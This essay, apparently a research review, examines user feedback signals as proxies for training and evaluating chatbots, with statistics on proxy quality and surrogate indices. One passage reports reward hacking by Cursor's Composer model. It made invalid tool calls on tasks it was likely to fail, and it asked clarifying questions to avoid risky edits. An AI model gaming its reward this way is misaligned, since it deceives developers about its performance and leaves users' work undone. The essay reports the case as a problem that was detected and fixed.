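Recommender systems provide some evidence about which actions deserve the most weight. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, platform staff compared how much different actions should count in a ranking formula designed to maximise retention. They generally gave more weight to longer engagement, such as watch time instead of a click, to actions that take effort, such as a long comment, and to actions that show intent, such as bookmarking a post or registering for an event. YouTube's experience fits this view. When it switched in 2012 from clicks alone to a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks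 fell at first, but retention later rose.

Most of this comes from practitioners' experience. They also agreed that the best weights are hard to estimate, because experiments have to be large and long, and because ordinary logs make it hard to separate the effect of an action from the kind of person who takes it. The points about effort and intent carry over fairly naturally to chat, where copying an answer into a document resembles bookmarking a post. The point about length does not carry over naturally, because users may spend the extra minutes correcting the chatbot.

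### Accepting and keeping code

In coding tools, whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is a plentiful signal and a close measure of its usefulness. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or rejects by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers respond within seconds to every suggestion it displays.

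A model that aimed only for a high acceptance rate could show a suggestion only when it was almost certain, and a model that aimed for the most acceptances could interrupt constantly. Jackson and colleagues explain their solution with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

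$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so every 1.5 to 2 hours the company releases a new version and collects users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions.

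The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is an improvement in a tool people use all day, although it does not show that programmers got more help.

An accepted suggestion can still be wrong. Cursor's agent makes larger changes by itself, and the company tracks what happens to them afterwards. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to read the user's replies. It treats moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success and pasting in an error report as a clear sign of failure. Code is unusual in that the user can run it to find out whether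 it works. Even so, code may survive because nobody has looked at it closely, and a security hole can remain for years.

Cursor trains Composer, one of the models behind its agent, on signals like these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In an A/B test, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

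The same account describes two cases of reward hacking. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor changed the reward. Nie and colleagues had the opposite problem at Meta, where thumbs-up data taught a classifier to undervalue clarifying questions. Like Cursor's edit-based reward, the thumbs-up data didn't measure whether a question was needed.

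Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. That is plausible for code, but they also report that they found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the edit rate, which was not part of the reward. They also claim that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is what a developer needs to establish.

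### Thumbs, emoji and written comments

A thumb or heart is a direct judgement of one response, and a fairly small number of them can train a useful classifier. Hong and colleagues trained one on about 17,000 marks, split equally between likes and dislikes. On a balanced test set, it predicted users' marks correctly 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 general models they tried, scored 75% without special training but recognised only 62% of the disliked answers, against 72% for the classifier. Real marks therefore contain information that general models do not easily infer. But they accumulate slowly. At 65 dislikes per 40,000 sessions, the roughly 8,600 dislikes in the training data correspond to more than five million sessions.

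The more serious problem is self-selection. Few people use these buttons, and those who do may want different things from everyone else. Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers and rate one response in 1,000, while the other 10% prefer long answers and rate one in 50. The second group then supplies 69% of all ratings. A new model that writes longer answers would get better ratings, even though only 10% of users would prefer them. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

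The users in Hong and colleagues' data were also self-selected, because they had all volunteered to share their conversations. Cunningham and colleagues say that a small fraction of social media users commonly accounts for most of the engagement, and that some people report or block posts strategically to affect what others see. Some platforms limit how much one person's feedback can count, which reduces the influence of heavy raters but doesn't recover the views of people who never rate.

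Negative feedback can be valuable even when it is rare, so chatbot developers may be making a mistake if they dismiss thumbs-down ratings as too scarce. People use Facebook's negative reactions about 0.5% as often as its positive ones. When the company added predictions of dislike to its ranking, based on small gestures such as closing a post, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

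Written comments take the most effort, so they are the most open to self-selection. They are also the only one of these marks that lets users explain what went wrong. That makes them more useful for finding faults, such as a broken image tool, than for estimating how many users are unhappy.

### Asking about a single answer

A developer can avoid much of this selection by choosing at random which responses to ask about. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys about individual posts. People can still ignore the question, so the sample is not perfectly random, but the developer knows who was asked and can compare them with those who answered.

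The wording of a survey question makes a large difference to the answers. Several platforms found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube responded with options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got different answers when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry and whether it would make people angry. For a chatbot, "Was this helpful?" and "Did this solve your problem?" may well give different rankings of the same two models.

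Because few people answer, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in actual answers. That is too little to judge an individual response, but it may be enough to compare versions if the errors don't favour one of them. Several platforms warned that the same predictor worked better on some topics and users than on others, so the errors may favour one version if the new one changes the mix of conversations.

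Multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this. Surveys therefore need the same testing as any other proxy.

### How much data each signal supplies

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model raises the rate of some signal by a tenth, for example from 10% of messages to 11%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of messages needed for each version is approximately:

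$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{(0.1\,p)^2} \approx 1{,}570\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *p* is the signal's current rate. The last column of the table shows how many messages it takes to collect 100,000 examples for training a classifier.

| Signal | Rate | Messages per version to detect a 10% rise | Messages for 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.1% | 1.6 million | 100 million |
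| Thanks or praise | 1.25% | 124,000 | 8 million |
| Any signal on a tenth of messages | 10% | 14,000 | 1 million |
| Correction or refined request | 26.5% | 4,400 | 380,000 |
| Another message | 61% | 1,000 | 160,000 |

These figures are too low because they are based on independent messages, and messages from the same person resemble one another. If each user contributes 20 messages and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. A test that uses the heart as its signal then needs about 4.5 million messages per version. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of Meta's traffic for a week. A product that did the same would need about 6.5 million messages a day.

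Real improvements are also often smaller than 10%. The amount of data needed to detect an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 2.28% rise, like the one in Composer's persistent edits, takes about 19 times as much data as detecting a 10% rise. For a signal as rare as the heart, that would be about 30 million messages per version, even if they were all independent.

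A model's predictions can supplement scarce ratings. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes a test of a coding agent with more than 15,000 users, which combined people's ratings with a model's predictions for unrated sessions. This narrowed the confidence intervals by 40% compared with a standard A/B test. Because the width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, achieving the same reduction with ratings alone would take about 2.8 times as many ratings.

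Surveys may need the fewest messages to detect an improvement. In the earlier example, users like 70% of responses but seldom leave a heart. An update that raises the share they like to 77% raises the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, which takes 1.6 million messages per version to detect. If the developer asks users directly whether they liked a response and they answer honestly, the developer needs about 670 answers per version by the same formula. Even if only one person in fifty responds, that means showing the question about 34,000 times. The heart comparison also works only if users stay equally willing to tap the button, and a warmer tone could change that without improving the answers.

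## Weighing the amount of data against its correlation with the outcome

A developer can work out from a signal's rate how much data it takes to detect a change in it, but not whether the change matters for the long-term outcome. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) combines both considerations into one number, called proxy quality. The paper comes from Google and concerns a large recommender system, but the formula applies to any product whose developer runs A/B tests, which assign users at random to an old or a new version.

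### Proxy quality

In each test, the new version has a true effect on the long-term outcome, Δ_O, and a true effect on the proxy, Δ_P. These are the effects the developer would find with unlimited users. A real test gives only an estimate of the proxy effect, Δ̂_P, which equals Δ_P plus random error from which users landed in each group. The developer uses this estimate to decide but cares about Δ_O. Proxy quality is therefore the correlation between Δ̂_P and Δ_O across many tests.

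The random error is unrelated to the true effects, so it adds nothing to the covariance. It does add its own variance, *s*², to the variance of the estimate. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the standard deviation of Δ_P gives the formula:

$$\text{corr}(\Delta_O,\hat\Delta_P)=\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta_O,\Delta_P)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\Delta_O)\,\big(\text{Var}(\Delta_P)+s^2\big)}}=\frac{\text{corr}(\Delta_O,\Delta_P)}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\text{Var}(\Delta_P)}}$$

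The numerator of the last fraction is the correlation between the true effects. It depends on the signal and on the kinds of changes the developer tests, and collecting more data does not raise it. It is also hard to estimate because the outcome is noisy. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) found that true effects accounted for only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the chosen outcome across 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando.

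The formula's denominator contains the noise ratio *s*²/Var(Δ_P). The sampling noise, *s*², is inversely proportional to the number of users, and Var(Δ_P) measures how much the developer's changes actually move the proxy. Surveys about the whole product have a low Var(Δ_P), however many people answer.

Take two invented signals. Signal A has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a noise ratio of 1 when each version has 10,000 users. Signal B has a correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio of 9. At that size A's quality is 0.5/√2, or 0.35, and B's is 0.8/√10, or 0.25. With ten times as many users, both noise ratios fall to a tenth and B overtakes A:

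| Users per version | Quality of A | Quality of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 41,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test as well as on the signals. A is almost at its ceiling by 100,000 users, so further data adds little. There would be no crossover if B's noise ratio were less than 2.56 times A's (the square of 0.8/0.5), because B would then be better at every size.

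Proxy quality also determines how often a decision goes the right way. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the estimate for a proxy of quality *q* has the same sign as the true effect on the outcome with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin q}{\pi}$$

With 10,000 users, A gives the right sign 62% of the time and B 58%. With 100,000 users, A rises to 66% and B to 70%. Unlimited data would bring B to only 80%.

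A rare signal such as the heart reaction can need hundreds of thousands of messages per version, or more, before it becomes the better proxy. By the earlier sample-size formula, a heart on 0.1% of messages needs 111 times as much data as a signal on 10% of them. Suppose the heart has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and the common signal has a correlation of 0.3, and new models typically shift either rate by about 5%. The common signal is then the better proxy up to about 257,000 messages per version, and the heart is better above that. If new models typically shift the rates by 2%, the crossover rises to about 1.6 million messages.

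The amount of data has to be weighed against correlation with the outcome when the most plentiful signals are not the best correlated, as was the case on a large recommender system. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments. Measures that detected changes more often tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome, defined as the number of daily users in the last week of a 30-day test. The short-term value of that same outcome had the highest correlation and detected the fewest changes. The correlations include some shared random error because the same users supplied both measurements, and this probably inflates the correlation most for the outcome's short-term value.

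### Combining several signals

A developer need not choose a single signal. Tripuraneni and colleagues also consider weighted averages of several, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The best weights maximise

$$\frac{w^\top \text{Cov}(\Delta_O,\Delta_P)}{\sqrt{w^\top\big(\text{Cov}(\Delta_P,\Delta_P)+\Xi\big)\,w}}$$

where *w* is the list of weights, Δ_P is now a list of effects, and Ξ holds the sampling noise of all the signals and the covariances between them. Investors solve the same problem when they choose a portfolio with the highest return for its risk, a measure known as the Sharpe ratio. A signal's covariance with the outcome plays the part of an asset's return, and the variance of the weighted average is the risk. An investor gains little by holding two shares that rise and fall together, and a developer gains little by giving heavy weights to two signals that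 do.

A mixture of signals A and B can have a higher quality than either signal alone. This example assumes that the signals are scaled so their true effects vary equally, that those effects have a correlation of 0.4, and that the noise in the two signals is unrelated. With 10,000 users per version, the best mixture gives 77% of the weight to A and has a quality of 0.42, against 0.35 for A alone. With 100,000 users, it gives 52% of the weight to B and has a quality of 0.67, against 0.58 for B alone. The best weights change gradually with the number of users, so the developer never has to switch abruptly from one signal to the other.

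Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 past A/B tests with roughly one million to 100 million users each. They used three measures that specialists considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters until they had evaluated the weights on every test. They compared the results with those of an existing method that uses the same weights for tests of every size.

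| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant effect | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture adapted to test size | 18% | 0.67 | 0.302 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 18% | 0.61 | 0.279 |
| Measure 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.174 |
| Measure 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.258 |
| Measure 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The proxy score counts the tests in which the proxy and the outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and scales the result. The adapted mixture beat the fixed one on this score even though only the fixed one had been fitted to maximise it. The margins are small, though, and the researchers estimated proxy quality with the same statistical model they used to choose the weights. A quality of 0.302 is also modest. By the formula above, a proxy of that quality gives the right sign in about 60% of tests, counting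 those where the true effect is tiny.

Zito and colleagues got a more striking result with a similar mixture, which they fitted on 300 experiments and applied to more than 500 that ran over the next six months. The mixture showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term outcome. When the long-term outcome moved significantly, the mixture did too in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the short-term outcome. The mixture never moved significantly in the wrong direction in this set, and it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses. Most of the additional detections came from experiments where the long-term outcome showed no clear change, so it is harder to know how many were correct, though on average the long-term outcome moved in the direction the mixture indicated.

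### Blending a proxy with the outcome itself

Sometimes the developer can measure the outcome during the test, but not precisely enough to rely on it. For example, a subscription service knows who has cancelled by the end of a test, but most product changes affect cancellations very little. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, asks how much weight to give the outcome and the proxy metrics in that case.

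The developer computes a blend, *a* times the estimated effect on the proxy plus (1 − *a*) times the estimated effect on the outcome, and releases the new version if the blend is significantly above zero. Chou looks for the value of *a* that yields the largest expected improvement in the outcome from the versions released. If true effects follow a normal distribution and the test is large enough, the best weights are approximately proportional to

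$$\Big(\Sigma+(1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\Big)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, in that order. Ω is the same matrix for the differences between individual users, and *n* is the number of users per version. Γ is the covariance of each true effect with the effect on the outcome, and *z* is the cutoff for significance. The term with Ω penalizes noisy measures, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

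For his simulations Chou chose a proxy whose true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with those on the outcome:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.08\\0.08&0.01\end{pmatrix},\quad \Omega=\begin{pmatrix}25&8\\8&16\end{pmatrix},\quad \Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}0.08\\0.01\end{pmatrix},\quad z=1.645$$

The factor 1 + *z*² is 3.706. With 1,000 users per version, the matrix to invert is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1853&0.1393\\0.1393&0.1286\end{pmatrix}$$

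The inverse of this matrix times Γ is proportional to 0.1286 × 0.08 − 0.1393 × 0.01 = 0.00889 for the proxy and 1.1853 × 0.01 − 0.1393 × 0.08 = 0.00071 for the outcome. The proxy's weight is therefore 0.00889/(0.00889 + 0.00071), or about 0.93. With 10,000 users, the penalty is a tenth as large. The two values become 0.00089 and 0.00331, and the proxy's weight falls to about 0.21.

Although the proxy's weight is only 0.21, a typical proxy effect adds more than twice as much to the blend as a typical outcome effect, because true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large in this simulation. At 100,000 users, the same formula gives the proxy a weight of about 0.02, so the outcome dominates.

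Chou's simulations also show a danger in relying on the proxy alone. Among versions with no true effect on the outcome, a developer would mistakenly release 5% when judging by the outcome, whatever the size of the test, and more when judging by the proxy. Under the proxy, the share released would rise with the number of users unless the correlation was perfect, because a larger test is better at detecting real changes in the proxy, including those that don't affect the outcome.

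At Netflix, Chou applied the rule to 15 A/B tests covering 50 new versions in total. The outcome was "plays" and the proxy was "clicks", which come earlier and are less closely tied to long-term engagement. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. At the median of 5 million users per version, the best blend gave 52% of the weight to clicks and 48% to plays. Below about 2 million users, the best blend used only clicks. With 25 million users, plays got about 90% of the weight.

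At every test size in the data, the blend had a higher expected return than either measure alone, and clicks alone did better than plays alone. Even Netflix's largest tests were therefore too small to justify ignoring clicks. Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the 15 tests and did not try the rules on new tests. A chatbot developer could not use Netflix's thresholds but could compute its own from a record of past tests.

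Chou shows that a developer with an excellent proxy should divide its users among many small tests, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger tests.

### From comparing versions to training a reward model

All these formulas are for choosing between versions of a product. A developer who trains a reward model also has to choose between many weak labels and a few good ones, but none of these papers tests whether proxy quality predicts which signal trains the better reward model. By analogy, more labels should reduce random error, while the signal's relationship to the outcome should limit what the reward model can learn.

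The analogy is imperfect because proxy quality is measured on averages over thousands of users, while a reward model has to score single responses. Return visits may rank two versions correctly and still be nearly useless as labels, because it is hard to tell which response led a user to return. Cheerful conversations attract extra hearts, which do little harm in an A/B test because both versions benefit equally, but can bias a reward model toward cheerful responses. Once a policy is trained on the signal, the correlation measured in past tests may no longer hold.

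Some evidence from recommender systems suggests that what developers learn from comparing versions can be useful in training. Zito and colleagues report that, while searching for proxies, they found several measures that correlated with the long-term outcome but were too narrow to include in the mixture. The company fed these measures into its machine-learning systems instead, and several of the resulting changes improved the long-term user experience.

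The most important property of a training signal is whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose a developer estimates the share of users who like a certain style of answer, and the signal overstates it by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 marks, the random error is about 1.6 points, and the typical total error is √(5² + 1.6²), or 5.2 points. With 100,000 marks, the total error only falls to 5.0 points. A survey without that bias would be as accurate with only 100 answers.

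Reward models are fairly robust to random label errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which randomly flipping labels reduced accuracy only once the share of flipped labels was large enough, although the models became less confident. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth. They then used each small model to pick the best of many responses. The highest true score they could reach this way grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same relationship held, with a slightly looser fit, when 33.6% of the labels were randomly wrong.

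This growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues did not test systematic bias. In their experiment, the labels came from the same scores that defined success, whereas a chatbot's user signals come from behaviour that only partly reflects the long-term outcome. More hearts would presumably help a reward model predict what earns hearts without closing the gap between hearts and satisfaction.

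*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for paid annotators: an error that consistently favours one kind of response shifts the reward model in that direction, and standard training does not remove the shift. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their training data and did not improve on their starting model. Adding pairs checked by people and language models did improve it. About 290,000 of these checked pairs, 1.8% of the pool, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Many of the unchecked labels came from language models, so this is not a direct test of user signals.

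*WorldPM* (2025) comes closer, because it trains on preferences from StackExchange, a public question-and-answer forum. Scaling up produced no consistent improvement on subjective evaluations. The paper attributes this partly to the evaluations, some of which favoured a particular style, while larger models became more neutral about style.

A developer with a small set of trusted labels can still get some value from biased ones. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how to mix the two during training. The expected squared error of each training step has three parts: the squared bias that the cheap labels bring in, random error that shrinks with *n*, the number of trusted labels, and random error that shrinks with the number of cheap ones. When cheap labels are very plentiful, the best weight on the trusted labels is

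$$a^{*}=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

Here *B* is the bias of the cheap labels and *S* is the part of the trusted labels' variance that the cheap labels cannot remove. If *B*² is 0.01 and *S* is 1, the trusted labels should get a third of the weight when there are 50 of them, half when there are 100 and 99% when there are 10,000. As in Chou's rule, the developer should rely less on the biased measure as data on the accurate one accumulates.

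Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the human labels for 5% of the training pairs and letting another model label the rest. These are the resulting reward models' accuracies on new pairs:

| How often the cheap labels agreed with people | Trusted labels only | Everything pooled equally | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
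| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels helped when the cheap ones were good and did harm when they were poor. In the last row, the mixture gained five points even though the cheap labels agreed with people no more often than chance. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than the information in those labels. Mixing them in may keep the model from overfitting a small set of trusted labels.

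In this experiment, the cheap labels came from models. To try the method with user signals, a developer would need both kinds of label for some of the same responses, because the method estimates bias from how the two kinds disagree. A chatbot company could get them by surveying a random sample of users about particular responses and recording whether they had given a thumbs up or down, copied the text or asked the question again.

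## Testing whether a signal predicts the long-term outcome

To weight signals by their correlation with the long-term outcome, a developer must first estimate that correlation. The quickest test uses only existing user logs. A more careful test uses the logs to build a model that predicts the outcome, then applies the model to an A/B test. Comparing many past A/B tests gives better evidence, and running one for months or years gives the best. Many developers have only logs, so they have to start there.

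### Correlation in user logs

The developer takes everyone who used the chatbot in January, notes who left a heart that month and checks who is still active in July. If the people who left hearts are more likely to be active, the heart predicts retention. The data already exist, so this may take only a day.

It is tempting to conclude that responses that earn hearts also keep users. That follows only if people who leave hearts would otherwise be just as likely to stay as everyone else, and usually they wouldn't. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 busy users, who write to it every day, and 1,000 occasional ones. Within each group, people who leave hearts are no more likely to stay than people who don't:

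| | Leave a heart | Still active after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Busy users | 20% | 80% |
| Occasional users | 2% | 30% |

In all, 166 of the 220 people who leave a heart (75%) stay, compared with 934 of the 1,780 who don't (52%). The heart predicts retention because most people who leave one are busy users. But a new version that led more people to leave hearts would not make any of them stay longer.

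Comparing busy users only with other busy users would solve the problem in this example. Real users also differ in ways that logs don't record, such as how much free time they have, and adjusting for the recorded differences can make an estimate worse. This happened at the music service Pandora, which ran a long experiment on a question that analysts often try to answer from logs. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe how Pandora gave nine random groups of listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months. Counting the control group, almost 35 million people took part. The researchers then tried to estimate the effect of ads from the logs of the control group alone, using several standard methods. These are the estimated effects of one more ad per hour:

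| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Logs, simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Logs, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Logs, using regional and age differences in advertisers' demand | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Logs, comparing each listener before and after | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The last method covers only people who were already active before the experiment. For them, the experiment gave −2.3% and −2.1%.

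One likely reason for the errors is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours run out of ads, so the logs would link long listening with few ads even if ads had no effect on listening. In the logs, more ads also appeared to reduce subscriptions to Pandora's ad-free version, but in the experiment each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

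Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads rather than testing whether an early signal predicts a later outcome, but hidden differences between users can distort both kinds of estimate. Without the experiment, Pandora could not have known that the simplest regression gave the closest estimate for listening hours, or that adjusting the regression made that estimate worse.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate index

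Medical researchers faced this problem before technology companies did. A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may measure tumour size instead. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published criteria for when such a surrogate can replace the real outcome. For a new version of a chatbot, with retention as the long-term outcome, the criteria require that the version changes both the signal and retention, that the signal is associated with retention, and that the signal accounts for the version's whole effect on retention.

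The requirement to capture the whole effect is the hardest to meet. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) expresses it as a conditional independence, which in the notation used here is:

$$Y \perp T \mid S, X$$

*Y* is the long-term outcome, *T* is the version a user received, *S* is the signal and *X* is what the developer knew about the user beforehand. The formula means that once the developer knows *S* and *X*, knowing *T* does not help predict *Y*.

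In the earlier example, the heart fails this test if the developer cannot tell busy users from occasional ones. Suppose a new version doubles the number of hearts in both groups and has no effect on retention. More busy users leave hearts, so they make up a smaller share of the users who don't. Retention among users who leave no heart is therefore 49% under the new version and 52% under the old one. The version helps predict who stays even among users with the same signal.

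A single signal is unlikely to capture everything a new model does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. A chatbot developer would start with logs that are old enough to show who stayed for six months. From these it would fit a model that predicts six-month activity from a user's first two weeks, including messages, hearts, corrections and days active. This prediction is the surrogate index:

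$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid S=s,\,X=x\big]$$

The developer then runs a two-week A/B test, computes the index for every user in it and subtracts the old version's average from the new version's:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}}\mu(S_i,X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}}\mu(S_i,X_i)$$

The result is an estimate of the new version's effect on six-month activity, five and a half months before anyone can observe that effect.

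*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate. First, no hidden factor may influence which version a user gets, and random assignment ensures this. Second, the signals must together meet Prentice's condition, an assumption known as surrogacy. Third, the signals must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old logs as in the new test, an assumption known as comparability. Comparability may fail if the developer fits a model to early enthusiasts and then applies it to people whose employers have just bought them a subscription.

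In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that an index based on employment in the first six quarters could have replaced nine years of employment data. The standard error of the index's estimate was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index leaves out later random variation. This precision can mislead a developer because, as Sigerson and colleagues warn, confidence intervals from such an index allow only for random error and not for bias from hidden differences between users.

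Adding signals makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but it doesn't remove those differences. In the example, an index fitted to the logs predicts a 75% chance of staying for people with a heart and a 52% chance for people without one. It predicts that the version that doubles hearts and changes nothing else will raise retention by 2.5 percentage points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) likewise finds that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

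Unlike a job-training course, a new chatbot model stays in use after the test and continues to affect people in ways that the first two weeks of signals cannot capture. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard index then estimates the lasting effect of a short exposure, not the effect of a permanent change. They instead predict each period's signals from the previous period's, accounting for users' continued exposure to the new version, until they reach the long-term date. In two experiments on WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced bias by about 60% compared with two simple ways of extrapolating from the test.

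### How a signal can rise while the outcome falls

If the version that doubled hearts also annoyed people enough to lower retention by one point, the index could still predict a gain of 2.5 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A change improves a surrogate that is correlated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the paradox can occur even if the signal causes the outcome. Suppose a fifth of users use the chatbot for work, and each visit in the first week makes them five percentage points more likely to stay. The rest use it for fun, and their visits don't affect whether they stay. A playful new version leads the casual users to make one more visit each and the work users to make two fewer. The average number of visits rises by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and a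 visit raises retention by one point on average across all users. But retention falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, because the work users are the only ones whose visits affect retention, and they visit less.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- Users with a higher signal tend to have a better outcome.
- For any level of the signal, at least as many users exceed it under the new version as under the old one.
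- Among users with the same signal, those with the new version do at least as well in the long run as those with the old one.

A developer can check the first condition in logs and the second in a short test. Checking the last one requires long-term results for the new version, but the developer was using a surrogate to avoid waiting for those results.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

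An index that breaks these assumptions may still lead to good decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared early and late results for 1,098 versions from 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used an autosurrogate, which predicts the long-term outcome from early values of the same measure. Their linear model predicted each user's 63-day average from the first 14 daily values.

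The two-week and two-month results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Agreement would have been about 79% even if a developer had declared every test inconclusive, because that share of versions had no significant effect after 63 days.

Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-week index, 79% had a significant positive effect after 63 days, and none had a significant negative one. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant positive effect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the improvements it missed. They consider this worthwhile because a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many tests.

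The comparison favours the index somewhat. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and the early and late results come from the same users, so they share some random error. Two months is also too short to reveal the slow reversals that other companies have found.

The 26 experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that autosurrogates are hard to beat. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. For a chatbot, an obvious autosurrogate is the number of days a user is active during the test. An autosurrogate would work less well for monthly subscriptions, because many users won't face a renewal decision during a two-week test. The participants also expected autosurrogates to do worse for new products and radical changes.

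Fewer people at the workshop supported elaborate indexes, partly because managers want to know why a number has moved. However, two organisations that had fitted indexes to logs reported that effects on these indexes correlated highly with long-term effects in A/B tests. Such checks often include too few long experiments to detect when an index fails to predict long-term effects.

Early activity is a useful benchmark for other signals, even though it is hard to train on. If thumbs or corrections don't improve a prediction of retention based on early activity, the developer has little evidence that they add information about retention. They may still help identify which responses people liked.

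### Comparing effects across past experiments

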